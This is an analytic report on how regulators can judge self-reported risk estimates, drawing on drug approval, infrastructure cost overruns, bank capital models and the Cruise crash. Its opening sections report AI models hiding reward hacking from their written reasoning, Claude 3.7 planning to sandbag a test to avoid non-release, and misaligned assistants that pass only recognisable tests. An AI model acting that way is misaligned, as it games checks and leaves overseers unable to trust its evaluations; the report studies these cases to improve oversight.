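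Google observed a less deliberate case while developing its Gemini models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task through a shortcut its developer did not intend. A coding model might disable the checks on its program instead of fixing the program, for example. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training put pressure on the written reasoning as well as on the results. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

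- Words related to hacking appeared 61 percent less often in the reasoning by the end of the run.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 percent more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the words appeared about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

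If a developer had based its risk estimate on how often the model's reasoning mentioned hacking, the estimate would have fallen by 61 percent during training while hacking became 26 percent more common. The ratio of actual to estimated hacking would have roughly tripled. That figure comes from one small run and an indirect measure of hacking, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere. The direction of the error matters more to a regulator than its size, because the developer could have reported the falling estimate in good faith.

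Repeating the test does not remove this error, because each repetition measures the same altered behaviour. The estimate becomes more precise without getting closer to the true risk. The error is also likely to be largest for the systems with the best results, since their developers may have trained hardest against the test. The calculations in the previous section would understate the selection effect in this case because they were based on the assumption that errors were independent of everything else.

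### When a model can tell tests from real use

Training against a test can even produce a system that behaves well only during tests, without anyone designing the deception. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers bred simulated organisms and tried to prevent fast reproduction by measuring it in test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else.

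Language models can sometimes recognize a test too. In another of their examples, the instructions for a biology test stated that a high score would prevent the release of the model, Claude 3.7. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers to stay below the threshold. It then noted that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted correct answers. This good result is hard to interpret because the model gave the presence of a test as a reason to behave well.

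Kovařík and colleagues use the example of a coding assistant to show how much such recognition can matter. A company gives the assistant 1,000 test tasks and releases it only if it never deliberately puts a security flaw in its code. After release, the assistant will do 10,000 tasks. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it will tend to insert flaws in real use. The value of a perfect test record depends on what a misaligned assistant would do during testing.

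If a misaligned model inserts a flaw in 1 percent of tasks, whether or not it is being tested, it has almost no chance of passing 1,000 tests. A perfect record would then lower the chance that the model is misaligned from 50 percent to less than 1 in 20,000.

If a misaligned assistant can always tell tests from real use, it passes every test. An aligned assistant would pass them too, so the company learns nothing from the test record, and the chance that its assistant is misaligned remains 50 percent.

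An assistant that cannot tell the two apart has to behave the same way in both. Kovařík and colleagues assume that it gains one unit for each flaw it inserts after release and nothing otherwise. If it inserts a flaw with probability p in each task, its expected gain is

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p,

which is the chance of passing all the tests times the number of flaws afterwards. The gain is largest when p is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant then has a 37 percent chance of passing, and inserts about ten flaws after release. A perfect record lowers the chance of misalignment from 50 to 27 percent, which is a much smaller change than in the first case, although the testing also keeps down the number of flaws.

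The hardest cases to judge are those where a model can tell tests from real use only some of the time. If real use often contains signs that never occur in tests, a misaligned model can behave well until it sees one, and the company will not catch it in testing however many tests it runs. If instead tests often contain giveaways and real use does not, the model may mistake a test without giveaways for real use and misbehave, so adding tests raises the chance of catching it.

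Most regulators would not know whether a misaligned assistant could recognize tests. Suppose a regulator starts with a 50 percent chance that an assistant is misaligned. If it is, the regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it could always recognize tests and so pass them, and a 90 percent chance that it would insert flaws 1 percent of the time in any setting. After 1,000 passes, the chance of misalignment is about 1 in 11, nearly all of it from the possibility that the assistant recognizes tests. A million more passes would leave it at about 1 in 11. To lower it, the regulator would need evidence that the tests resemble real use closely enough that the assistant could not tell them apart.

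Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations and warn against applying the results where the assumptions fail. They also acknowledge that some people expect companies to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. If either happens, a long run of passes will again be strong evidence.

### When it pays to apply with a bad product

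Developers also decide whether to apply, and so determine which systems the regulator assesses. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the regulator) sets the rules for an agent (the developer) that has its own interests and knows more than the principal. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to statistical tests, with drug approval as the main example.

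Suppose a trial costs a company $10 million. The regulator approves 80 percent of the effective drugs that go through a trial and 5 percent of the ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective can expect only $5 million from the trial, so it does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect $50 million and will apply.

Now suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and all of them go to trial. For every 21 drugs, the regulator approves on average one ineffective drug (5 percent of 20) and 0.8 effective ones, so about 56 percent of approved drugs are ineffective. With the smaller prize, every approved drug would have been effective, even though the trial and the standard of evidence were the same.

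The general condition follows directly. Let p be the chance that the regulator approves a bad product, R the profit from approval, and C the cost of applying. Applying with a bad product brings in pR on average and costs C, so it doesn't pay as long as

pR ≤ C, or equivalently p ≤ C/R.

If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the regulator has to keep the false approval rate at or below 1 percent to make applying unprofitable for companies with ineffective drugs. Lowering the rate from 5 to 0.5 percent means these companies would lose money on average by applying, so they stay away. A stricter standard therefore changes who applies as well as the share of applicants that pass. The running example leaves out this deterrent effect because its 1,000 developers apply whatever the limit is.

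Bates and colleagues check the condition against three simplified versions of US drug approval rules, assuming the final trials cost $50 million in total. Dividing that cost by the chance of a false approval gives the profit at which a company with a placebo would break even.

| Simplified rule | Chance that a placebo is approved | Break-even profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two trials must succeed | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
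| One trial must succeed at a stricter level | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Either of two trials must succeed | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The first rule deters bluffing for all but the most profitable drugs. The third fails to deter it even for a drug with fairly ordinary profits, because the company can count the better of two results. Bates and colleagues describe the third rule as looser than the Food and Drug Administration's usual practice, but point out that the agency approved the drug Aduhelm after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

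### Licences that grow with the evidence

A regulator could also satisfy the condition by limiting what approval is worth. Bates and colleagues propose a licence that caps the company's profit according to the strength of its evidence, measured with an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here, the hypothesis is that the product is bad. If the cap is the cost of applying, C, multiplied by the e-value, a company with a bad product can expect the licence to be worth at most C, so it cannot expect to profit after paying to apply.

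In the drug example, one valid e-value is the probability of the trial's result if the drug is effective, divided by its probability if the drug is ineffective. A success gives 80/5 = 16, and a failure gives 20/95, or about 0.21. For an ineffective drug the average is 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 1, as required. The company could then earn up to $160 million after a successful trial and about $2 million after a failed one. A company with an effective drug can expect a licence worth about $128 million for its $10 million trial. If it wants a billion-dollar licence, it needs an e-value of 100 and therefore a more convincing trial.

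Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator which doesn't know what share of products are bad gets the best worst-case result if and only if bad products can't make a profit in expectation. The worst outcome is then that nobody applies. If bad products were profitable in expectation, enough of them might enter to make the whole regime harmful. The theorem assumes that the regulator can enforce a cap on profits, but the Food and Drug Administration doesn't limit profits, and a regulator of AI might find it easier to limit the number of customers.

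Two later papers make the applicant's choices more realistic. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let companies choose both whether to apply and how large a trial to run. In their model, a company whose product is worse than existing ones always runs the smallest trial the rules permit, because a larger one would cost more and be more likely to expose the product. The poorly tested group of applicants in the previous section could therefore arise because companies choose small trials, and it would contain a disproportionate share of the dangerous systems. Regulators can counter this by setting a minimum trial size.

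Hossain and colleagues also account for good products that never reach the regulator. A stricter standard discourages developers from seeking approval for some of these, especially when the market is small compared with the cost of a trial. Using data on three large categories of drugs, they find that the conventional 5 percent threshold is about right for a drug with the median revenue in those markets. By the same logic, a single threshold for all products would be too loose for the most profitable ones.

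*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, October 2026) extends the licences to evidence that accumulates over time. An applicant that can stop testing whenever the results look good has many chances to get lucky, like a developer that repeats a test. The paper addresses this with e-processes, which are running measures of evidence whose expected value for a bad product is at most 1 no matter when the applicant stops.

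In one of their schemes, the regulator grants part of the reward each time the evidence first reaches a milestone. A bad product's evidence has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching level a. Suppose applying costs $10 million, and the regulator permits $100 million of profit at level 20 and another $5 billion at level 1,000. The expected reward for a bad product is then at most $5 million from each milestone, or $10 million in total, so an applicant still can't expect to profit from applying with one. The guarantee fails if the applicant can leave unfavourable results out of the record.

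### Large and small developers

The condition p ≤ C/R assumes that testing costs the same for everyone. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) examines what happens when the cost differs between firms. In its model, a firm knows more than the regulator about its product's quality. The firm can run up to two tests, whose results the regulator sees, and may apply or withdraw at each stage.

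They find that the type of firm responsible for most bad approvals depends on how long testing lasted. When tests are expensive, a firm with a weak product is tempted to apply after one success instead of paying for a second test that might go badly. The regulator anticipates this and refuses more of the early applications from firms with high testing costs. It puts more trust in firms that can test cheaply, usually the large ones, so it approves more of their bad products.

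After long testing, the pattern reverses, and bad approvals come disproportionately from small firms. A firm that keeps paying for expensive tests shows that it believes in its product, so the regulator gives it more credit. In either case, the regulator can deter the worst products but has trouble separating those just below its standard from those that meet it.

Carpenter and Ting compared these predictions with about 25 years of American approvals of new drugs. They found consistent support for the more surprising prediction, that smaller firms account for more errors under particular conditions. The evidence is observational, so other differences between firms might explain some of this result. Their data also show how much selection happens before the regulator is involved. Of the 16,723 drugs they could track that had gone beyond preclinical research, companies submitted only 2,789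 for approval, or about one in six.

If the model applies to AI, a regulator that approves systems after brief testing should be careful with the large developers it is most inclined to trust.

### The condition applied to frontier AI

A frontier developer's potential profit could be far larger than the cost of a safety evaluation. Suppose the evaluation costs $10 million and approval is worth $10 billion. The chance of a false approval then has to be at most 0.1 percent to deter developers from submitting unsafe systems. In the running example, a system with ten times the permitted risk passes 16 percent of the time, so applying would have to cost about $1.6 billion to deter its developer. Even a system with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of a serious accident, a thousand times the limit, has a 0.13 percent chance of passing. Its developer could expect an average return of about $13.5 million,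 before subtracting the $10 million evaluation cost.

The money a developer has already spent on training should not affect its decision to apply, because only further costs count. If a test consists of 1,000 questions, like the Chinese one, those costs may be small. A developer whose service is slightly below the standard, with a one in six chance of passing, should apply whenever a launch is worth more than six times the cost of the test.

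The regulator could make false approvals rarer by tightening the limit, but it would also reject more good applicants. To give the system with a risk of 1 in 1,000 only a 0.1 percent chance of passing, the limit on estimated risk would have to be about 1 in 1.2 million. A system with a true risk of 1 in 100,000, well within the original limit, would then pass only 14 percent of the time. With more accurate tests, whose typical error was a factor of 2 instead of 10, the original limit of 1 in 10,000 would be enough.

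Penalties after an accident make a false approval less valuable to the developer, but they work poorly for rare disasters. If the system with a risk of 1 in 1,000 were on the market for one year, the penalty would have to be nearly $10 trillion to make applying unprofitable, because the developer would probably never have to pay it. No company could pay that much, and one that expected a smaller penalty to bankrupt it would ignore any amount beyond that.

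Fear of accidents or a damaged reputation, and their own principles, may still stop developers from submitting dangerous systems. The calculation includes only money, so it shows that the cost of evaluation is a weak deterrent, not that developers will bluff.

### Developers who don't know the risk

The deterrence condition discourages only applicants that know their product is bad. The companies in Bates and colleagues' example know whether their drugs work, but an AI developer may not know how dangerous its system is.

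Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, study applicants that are unsure. A company that chooses to apply reveals that it thinks its chance of approval is worth the cost, and this gives the regulator an upper bound on the company's own doubts. The bound can be loose. Take the drug trial with the smaller prize of $100 million, where a company that knows its drug is ineffective stays out. A company that is unsure will apply as long as it sees at least a 10 percent chance of approval. That is the case even if it thinks the drug is 93 percent likely to be ineffective:

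0.93 × 5% + 0.07 × 80% ≈ 10%.

If every applicant had that much doubt and the doubt was justified, about 47 percent of approved drugs would be ineffective, even though the deterrence condition holds. Shi and colleagues also allow for risk aversion, which makes doubtful companies less willing to apply. But the bound limits only what a company believes, so an overconfident developer will still apply with a dangerous system.

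At the other extreme, a developer might know nothing about its system beyond the test results it files. Its decision to apply would then give the regulator no extra information. The applicants would be like those in the running example, so the selection effect from noise would be just as large.

Systems that behave differently under test are a problem for any version of the condition. If a dangerous system can recognize tests and pass them all, p is close to 1, and its developer would be deterred only if applying cost as much as approval is worth. Licences based on e-values have the same problem, because their guarantee depends on knowing what results a bad product would produce. If a bad system could produce the same results as a safe one, a valid e-value would have to average at most 1 for both, and the developer of a safe system could not expect a licence worth more than the cost of applying.

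## Telling deliberate misstatement apart from selection

Suppose the regulator in the running example learns after some years that the systems it approved are typically 8 times as risky as their developers stated. Selection among honest but noisy estimates would produce that gap, but so would developers who knew the true risks and divided them by 8. The regulator would want to punish developers who lied and not those who made honest errors, but it can't distinguish them by the average error among approved systems. Researchers who study roads and railways have argued for more than a decade about the same problem with cost overruns.

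### The case for strategic misrepresentation

Governments decide whether to build a railway, bridge or road partly on a forecast of its cost. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the forecast at the time of the decision to build with the final cost for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. After adjusting for inflation, costs exceeded the forecast in 86 percent of the projects.

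| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 20% | 30 |
| All | 28% | 39 |

Rail demand forecasts were worse. According to *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), passenger traffic on new railways averaged 51 percent below forecast, or 40 percent below with two unusual German projects included. Road traffic averaged about 10 percent above forecast.

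Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest mistakes could not explain the cost overruns. If forecasters were merely inaccurate, they should overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them. Honest forecasters should also learn from experience, but the overruns were as large at the end of the 70-year sample as at the beginning. Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected optimism as the main cause for the same reason, since a whole profession was unlikely to stay overoptimistic for 70 years. The remaining explanation was strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate understatement of costs or risks to win approval.

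The motive for deliberate misstatement is easy to find. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe a local government that competes with others for state funds, knows more about its project than the state does, and gains by making the project look cheap. Their clearest example is the Sydney Opera House. The premier of New South Wales publicized a budget of 7 million Australian dollars, set low to win approval, and rushed construction so that no successor could stop it. The building eventually cost 102 million.

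Some planners have admitted to deliberately misstating forecasts. The researcher Martin Wachs interviewed people who had worked on public transport forecasts, and many told him they had to "cook" the numbers to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimate and raised its passenger forecast for a local politician. In Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2009), a planner interviewed in Britain says that planners like him often know the real costs but find it difficult to report them, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. If this is common, the projects that look best on paper are the ones whose costs are most understated, and governments end up building some of the worst projects.

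The interviews show that misrepresentation happens, but not how much of the 28 percent it accounts for. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues wrote that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause. Their case for projects as a whole therefore depends on the claim that honest errors would centre on zero.

### How selection produces the same overruns

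That claim does not account for the selection effect. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that if forecasts are right on average across all proposals and have even a slight influence on which projects get built, they will be too favourable on average for those projects.

A simulation tested how large the selection effect could be, using 461 proposals that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. It treated the stated costs and benefits as true and added noise to create forecasts that were right on average. It then picked the 100 proposals with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. With noise of 0.3, a typical error of about 30 percent, the chosen projects cost about 15 percent more than forecast, and their benefits were overstated by about as much. With noise of 0.5, both figures rose to about 30 percent.

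Stronger competition made the errors larger. When Eliasson and Fosgerau copied the list ten times and chose only a tenth of the enlarged list, noise of 0.4 produced cost overruns of almost 40 percent. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50 percent, so selection alone could plausibly produce most of them.

The lack of improvement in forecasts over 70 years doesn't prove intent either. If forecasters' estimates are right on average across all proposals, they have no bias to correct, and overruns among the chosen projects will shrink only if forecasts become more precise.

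Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. They write that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but "cannot refute his conclusion".

A rough comparison suggests that selection explains the original average overrun for all 258 projects better than the average for rail. The overruns across all the projects had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. If the noise is about that large, the Swedish simulation would give an average overrun of a little over 20 percent, not far from the 28 percent observed. For rail, the same calculation gives about 20 percent, compared with the 45 percent observed, though fiercer competition for rail funding could account for much of the difference.

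Rail passenger forecasts are much harder to explain by selection alone. They averaged about twice the actual traffic, an overstatement more than three times as large as the simulation produced at its highest noise level. Optimism or deceit probably also contributed. Road traffic forecasts fit neither selection nor deceit well, because each should have made them too high.

### What Swedish projects show about timing

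Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in a national plan, so the sample was not limited to completed projects. Estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average from then until a project was ready for construction. They changed little after that. The 276 projects that Sweden completed between 2004 and 2022 cost on average only 4 percent more than estimated at the final go-ahead, and the median difference was 1 percent.

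This fits the selection account. The Swedish government can formally drop a project at several checkpoints, but it rarely drops one that has entered the plan. Most of the selection is therefore based on the early, uncertain estimate. The estimate at the final go-ahead has little influence on whether the project proceeds, so selection should bias it little, which is consistent with the 4 percent figure.

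However, a dishonest promoter would produce the same timing, because it would understate the cost while the project was competing for a place in the plan and have no reason to continue once the project had that place. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) found a similar pattern in the Netherlands. Costs rose mainly between the decision to build and the start of construction, and most projects then came in under budget during construction. The study attributed the early increases to optimism and politics.

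Eliasson doubts that the agency behind the Swedish estimates had much reason to cheat, because its budget depends on the total national grant rather than the forecasts for particular projects. He thinks outside promoters, such as towns that want a railway, do have a reason. Costs can also rise without selection or deceit. Planners add features to a project once it is safe from cancellation, and landowners whose cooperation the project needs can demand expensive concessions.

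Planners may also have estimated the most likely cost of each project rather than the average cost. Costs rose by 20 percent or less on half of the projects and by more than 50 percent on a quarter. The most common change was close to zero, which suggests that the early estimates were of the most likely cost. When a few projects go badly wrong, the most likely cost is lower than the average, so these estimates would be too low on average even if the government built every project.

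Flyvbjerg has since accepted part of the objection. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, examined 2,062 public projects and found average cost overruns of about 40 percent. They acknowledge that the sample would lean toward underestimated costs even if the estimates were "honest and balanced", because it leaves out unbuilt projects. They do not cite Eliasson and Fosgerau, and they still conclude that the main problem is bias rather than error. But they put more weight on optimism, which the 2002 paper had rejected as a primary cause. Flyvbjerg has thus attributed similar overruns first mainly to lying and later largely to self-deception, so the overruns alone probably cannot show whether the estimates were deliberately misstated.

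Eliasson thinks the cause of these errors matters less than people suppose, because the remedy is always for governments to be willing to cancel projects that turn out to be poor value. Similarly, a regulator that can withdraw an approval would limit the harm from both honest and dishonest underestimates of risk, though it still needs to know the cause before it sets penalties.

### Tests that separate the two explanations

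The regulator can learn more from the applications it refused. In the running example, where all developers are honest, the estimates for refused systems are typically about twice the true risk. If the developers had instead known the true risks and reported one-eighth of them, the true risk of the refused systems would also be 8 times the stated risk. Unlike a railway that was never built, a refused AI system already exists, so the regulator could have a random sample of refused systems tested again.

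This test would miss developers who understate the risk only when doing so turns a refusal into an approval. Those developers have no reason to go far below the limit, so their estimates would cluster just under it. With 1,000 honest applicants, about 21 estimates should fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 12,600, just inside the limit, and about 23 in the equally wide range just outside it. If the regulator found 60 in the first range and 5 in the second, it could rule out simple noise. It could not conclude that anyone had lied, because developers who repeat a test until they pass would produce the same pattern.

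Eliasson and Fosgerau derived a check that needs only approved cases. If selection is biasing the estimates, the approved options that turn out worst should have the largest errors, because they needed the most favorable errors to be approved. In the running example, the risk of an approved system is underestimated 33-fold on average if its true risk is 1 in 1,000, but only about twofold if its true risk is 1 in 100,000. A difference like this is evidence of selection, but it doesn't rule out misstatement, because all the developers could also have divided their figures by the same number.

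A regulator can also check whether the error grows with what the applicant stands to gain. A developer has more reason to misstate its figures when approval is worth $10 billion than when it is worth $10 million, whereas noise doesn't depend on the value of approval. However, projects with more at stake often differ in other ways. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that forecasts for roads were more accurate than those for rail, bridges and tunnels because American states receive most highway money by formula, while the other projects more often have to win a vote. But if roads don't compete, there is also less selection among them, so the same contrast would appear even if all the forecasts were honest. A regulator should therefore compare applicants that have different stakes but face the same limit and test equally well.

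The most direct test is to have two assessors rate the same system when only one of them gains from a low estimate. If their estimates differ only because of noise, that assessor's should be lower about half the time. Consistently lower estimates from that assessor would suggest that the incentive is affecting them. A regulator could run this test by having developers assess one another's systems, provided they had no interest in making a rival look dangerous.

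### Banks' estimates of their own risk

German banks went through something close to this last test after 2007. Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Older rules fixed the capital requirement for an ordinary company loan. Basel II, an international agreement, allowed large banks to use their own statistical models instead. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and the lower the estimate, the less capital it needs for the loan.

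In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) made use of Germany's gradual introduction of the change. Supervisors had to approve each bank's models one loan portfolio at a time, which took years, and the banks also reported default estimates for portfolios still awaiting approval. A company that borrowed from two banks might therefore have one loan whose estimate determined how much capital the bank had to hold and another whose estimate did not. Both banks were estimating the same quantity, the chance that the company would default in the coming year.

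For the same company in the same year, estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than estimates that did not. At the median estimate, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The comparison also accounted for differences between banks, because each of the 45 banks that adopted the models had some loans with each kind of estimate during the transition.

In every year from 2008 to 2012, companies whose loans came under the new rules defaulted more often than the banks had estimated. For loans not yet under the new rules, the estimates matched the default rate closely in the first year and were slightly too high afterwards. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed 34.7 billion euros more capital, an increase of 76 percent, for the loans assessed with their own models.

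The error was also larger where banks had more to gain from understating risk. It was largest for the safest borrowers, where a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital the most. Banks that were short of capital reported lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty, and banks that relied more on lending reported lower estimates than those that relied on it less. These comparisons used only loans under the new rules, so the objection that supervisors approved unusual portfolios first does not apply.

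Selection without deliberate misstatement could still explain part of the result. Once a lower risk estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold, the bank gains more by lending to companies whose risk its model happens to underestimate, so its new loans will include more of them. Two other findings are consistent with this. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, and the estimates were further off for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before.

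The interest rates are harder to reconcile with honest selection. Banks charged an average of 8.8 percent on loans under the new rules and 7.9 percent on the others, although they reported lower risk estimates for the first group. When lending to the same company, they charged about the same or more under the new rules. A bank that believed its lower estimates should have been willing to charge less. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks were aware of the risk, although they had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

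They also say their paper is not about outright fraud. They think the new rules changed the banks' incentives, which affected how well the models measured risk. The problem was worse under the version of the rules that left more of the calculation to the bank.

Interest rates were useful because they showed what the banks did when their own money was at stake. An AI regulator could look for similar evidence, such as how much accident insurance a developer buys or what its staff predicted before they knew the regulator's limit. If those figures imply a much higher risk than the application states, chance error is unlikely to explain the difference.

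### Cruise's incomplete account of a crash

These tests can reveal a pattern across many applicants, but proving that one company misled a regulator usually takes documents. The events at Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, are unusually well documented. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

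When Cruise staff met officials the next day, they did not mention the dragging, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full recording over a poor internet connection and had meant it to show what happened without their having to explain. The lawyers blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive.

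Cruise's written crash report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, also left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise's permits rested largely on the company's own tests and certificate, and California's rules allowed the department to suspend them if the company misrepresented safety information. The department did so on October 24, 2023, and also cited the danger to the public. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal regulator and a criminal fine of $500,000, about $2.1 million in total. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the company, so losing the permits was probably a much stronger deterrent than the fines. General Motors stopped funding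 the taxi business in December 2024.

Selection cannot explain the omission, because Cruise knew the fact it left out. But Cruise filed the false report two years after California first allowed it to deploy its cars, so the report isn't evidence that Cruise had understated the risk when it applied. A company that was honest in its application can still be dishonest about an accident, and a regulator that checks companies' earlier estimates against their accident reports needs both to be accurate.

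California has since changed some of its rules. In April 2025 the department published draft rules that would ask companies for more detailed reports on system failures and let officials restrict part of a fleet without suspending the whole permit. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices give the department a record of the cars' behavior that doesn't come from the manufacturers.

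## What happens to drugs and medical devices after approval

Since 1938 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided whether companies may sell new drugs, largely on evidence the companies produce themselves. Its rules now block most of the ways an applicant can make a product look better than it is, so problems that emerge after approval show how much a careful regulator still misses.

### How the FDA limits selection

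*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares drug regulation with proposals for frontier AI. It explains that a company may test an unapproved drug on people in the United States only if the drug has investigational status from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA therefore knows about trials before they produce results. When the trials are over, the company files all its evidence together.

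| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The company registers each trial before it starts | Filing only the trials that went well |
| It names the main outcome, or endpoint, before it has data | Choosing whichever outcome looks best afterwards |
| Usually, two separate trials must succeed | Approval on one lucky result |
| It hands over the records of individual patients | Leaving out inconvenient patients |
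| The agency's statisticians rerun the analysis | Choosing a flattering statistical method |

A drug that does nothing has about a 0.06 percent chance of succeeding in two trials out of two. If its maker could secretly run ten trials and submit the best two, the drug would pass about 2.5 percent of the time, or 40 times as often. Choosing the endpoint after seeing the results does even more damage. If the maker could choose among 20 independent outcomes, a useless drug would succeed in a single trial about 40 percent of the time instead of 2.5 percent.

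The FDA has traditionally asked for at least two well-controlled trials, although *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that faster routes to approval often allow fewer and shorter ones. If every developer in the running example had to pass two independent tests instead of one, the regulator would approve 113 of the 1,000 systems instead of 240, and the share of approved systems that exceed the limit would fall from 55 percent to 33 percent. The regulator would also refuse about half of the systems within the limit, up from a third.

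Both estimates would still be about 4.6 times too low for the approved systems, so an accurate figure would require a new test that was not used to decide approval.

American regulators were once the only ones to demand access to patient records. According to Carpenter and Ezell, European regulators long accepted summaries of trial data but later moved toward the stricter American approach.

### Why promising drugs disappoint in larger trials

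Companies test drugs in phases. Phase 1 checks for toxicity, phase 2 tests the drug on a modest number of patients, and phase 3 tests it on many more. A company takes a drug into phase 3 because it did well in phase 2, so the phase 2 results of these drugs overestimate, on average, how well they work. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* puts the failure rate in phase 3 at about 45 percent and notes that statisticians warned of this overestimation more than 30 years ago.

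The review *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* compared the expected and observed benefits of treatments in major heart-disease trials. The typical plan assumed that the treatment would lower the risk of the main outcome by 28 percent, but the typical observed reduction was 9 percent. The benefit was smaller than expected in 82 percent of the trials.

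Selection probably accounts for part of this gap, but the planners' expectations did not come only from phase 2 results. Planners also have a reason to be optimistic, because a trial needs fewer patients if the expected effect is large. Their expectations were less accurate when they gave a justification than when they gave none. Selection could explain this if the usual justification was encouraging results from an earlier trial, because selection inflates such results.

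This disappointment mostly happens before approval, so the public is protected from it. Phase 3 trials collect new data on drugs that were chosen for their phase 2 results. *Combined assessment of early and late‐phase outcomes in orphan drug development* explains that requiring success in phase 2 causes no bias if the phase 3 data are analysed separately. The bias returns if reviewers pool the two trials, or informally treat the phase 2 success as support for the phase 3 result, which is tempting for rare diseases because there are few patients. An AI regulator would face the same temptation if a developer's application combined the final safety test with the earlier tests used to choose that version.

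### Harms that appear after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. The agency later took safety action on 71 of them, or 32 percent. It added 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent warnings on a drug's label, and issued 59 safety communications. Companies withdrew three drugs for safety reasons. The first action typically came 4.2 years after approval.

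The 32 percent figure measures how often the FDA learned something important about a drug's risks after approving it. Most of these drugs stayed on sale, and a drug can be worth taking despite a serious new warning, so the figure is not a rate of mistaken approvals.

Many harms are discovered only after approval because they are rare or slow to appear. The Hospitalist reports that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 5,000 patients. If 1,000 people take it in a trial, there is only an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one case, and doctors might not attribute one case to the drug. If a million people take it after approval, about 200 will have liver failure.

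Nearly every trial of that size would find no cases or one case, whether or not the drug was harmless, so the result has little influence on approval. This problem is separate from the selection effect, and better rules about filing and analysis would not fix it. The trial would have to be much larger, or the agency would have to keep monitoring the drug after approval.

Some of the later safety actions may still come from selection, where a trial was large enough to detect a harm but underestimated it by chance. Drugs that received accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market before the final evidence is in, had safety actions at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. But small trials produce noisier estimates and also miss more rare harms, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the higher rate.

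### Approvals just before a deadline

Downing and colleagues also found that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline had safety actions at 1.9 times the rate of others. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees toward the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA promises to decide most applications within a fixed time. The idea that these deadlines might lead to bad approvals came from a 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn.

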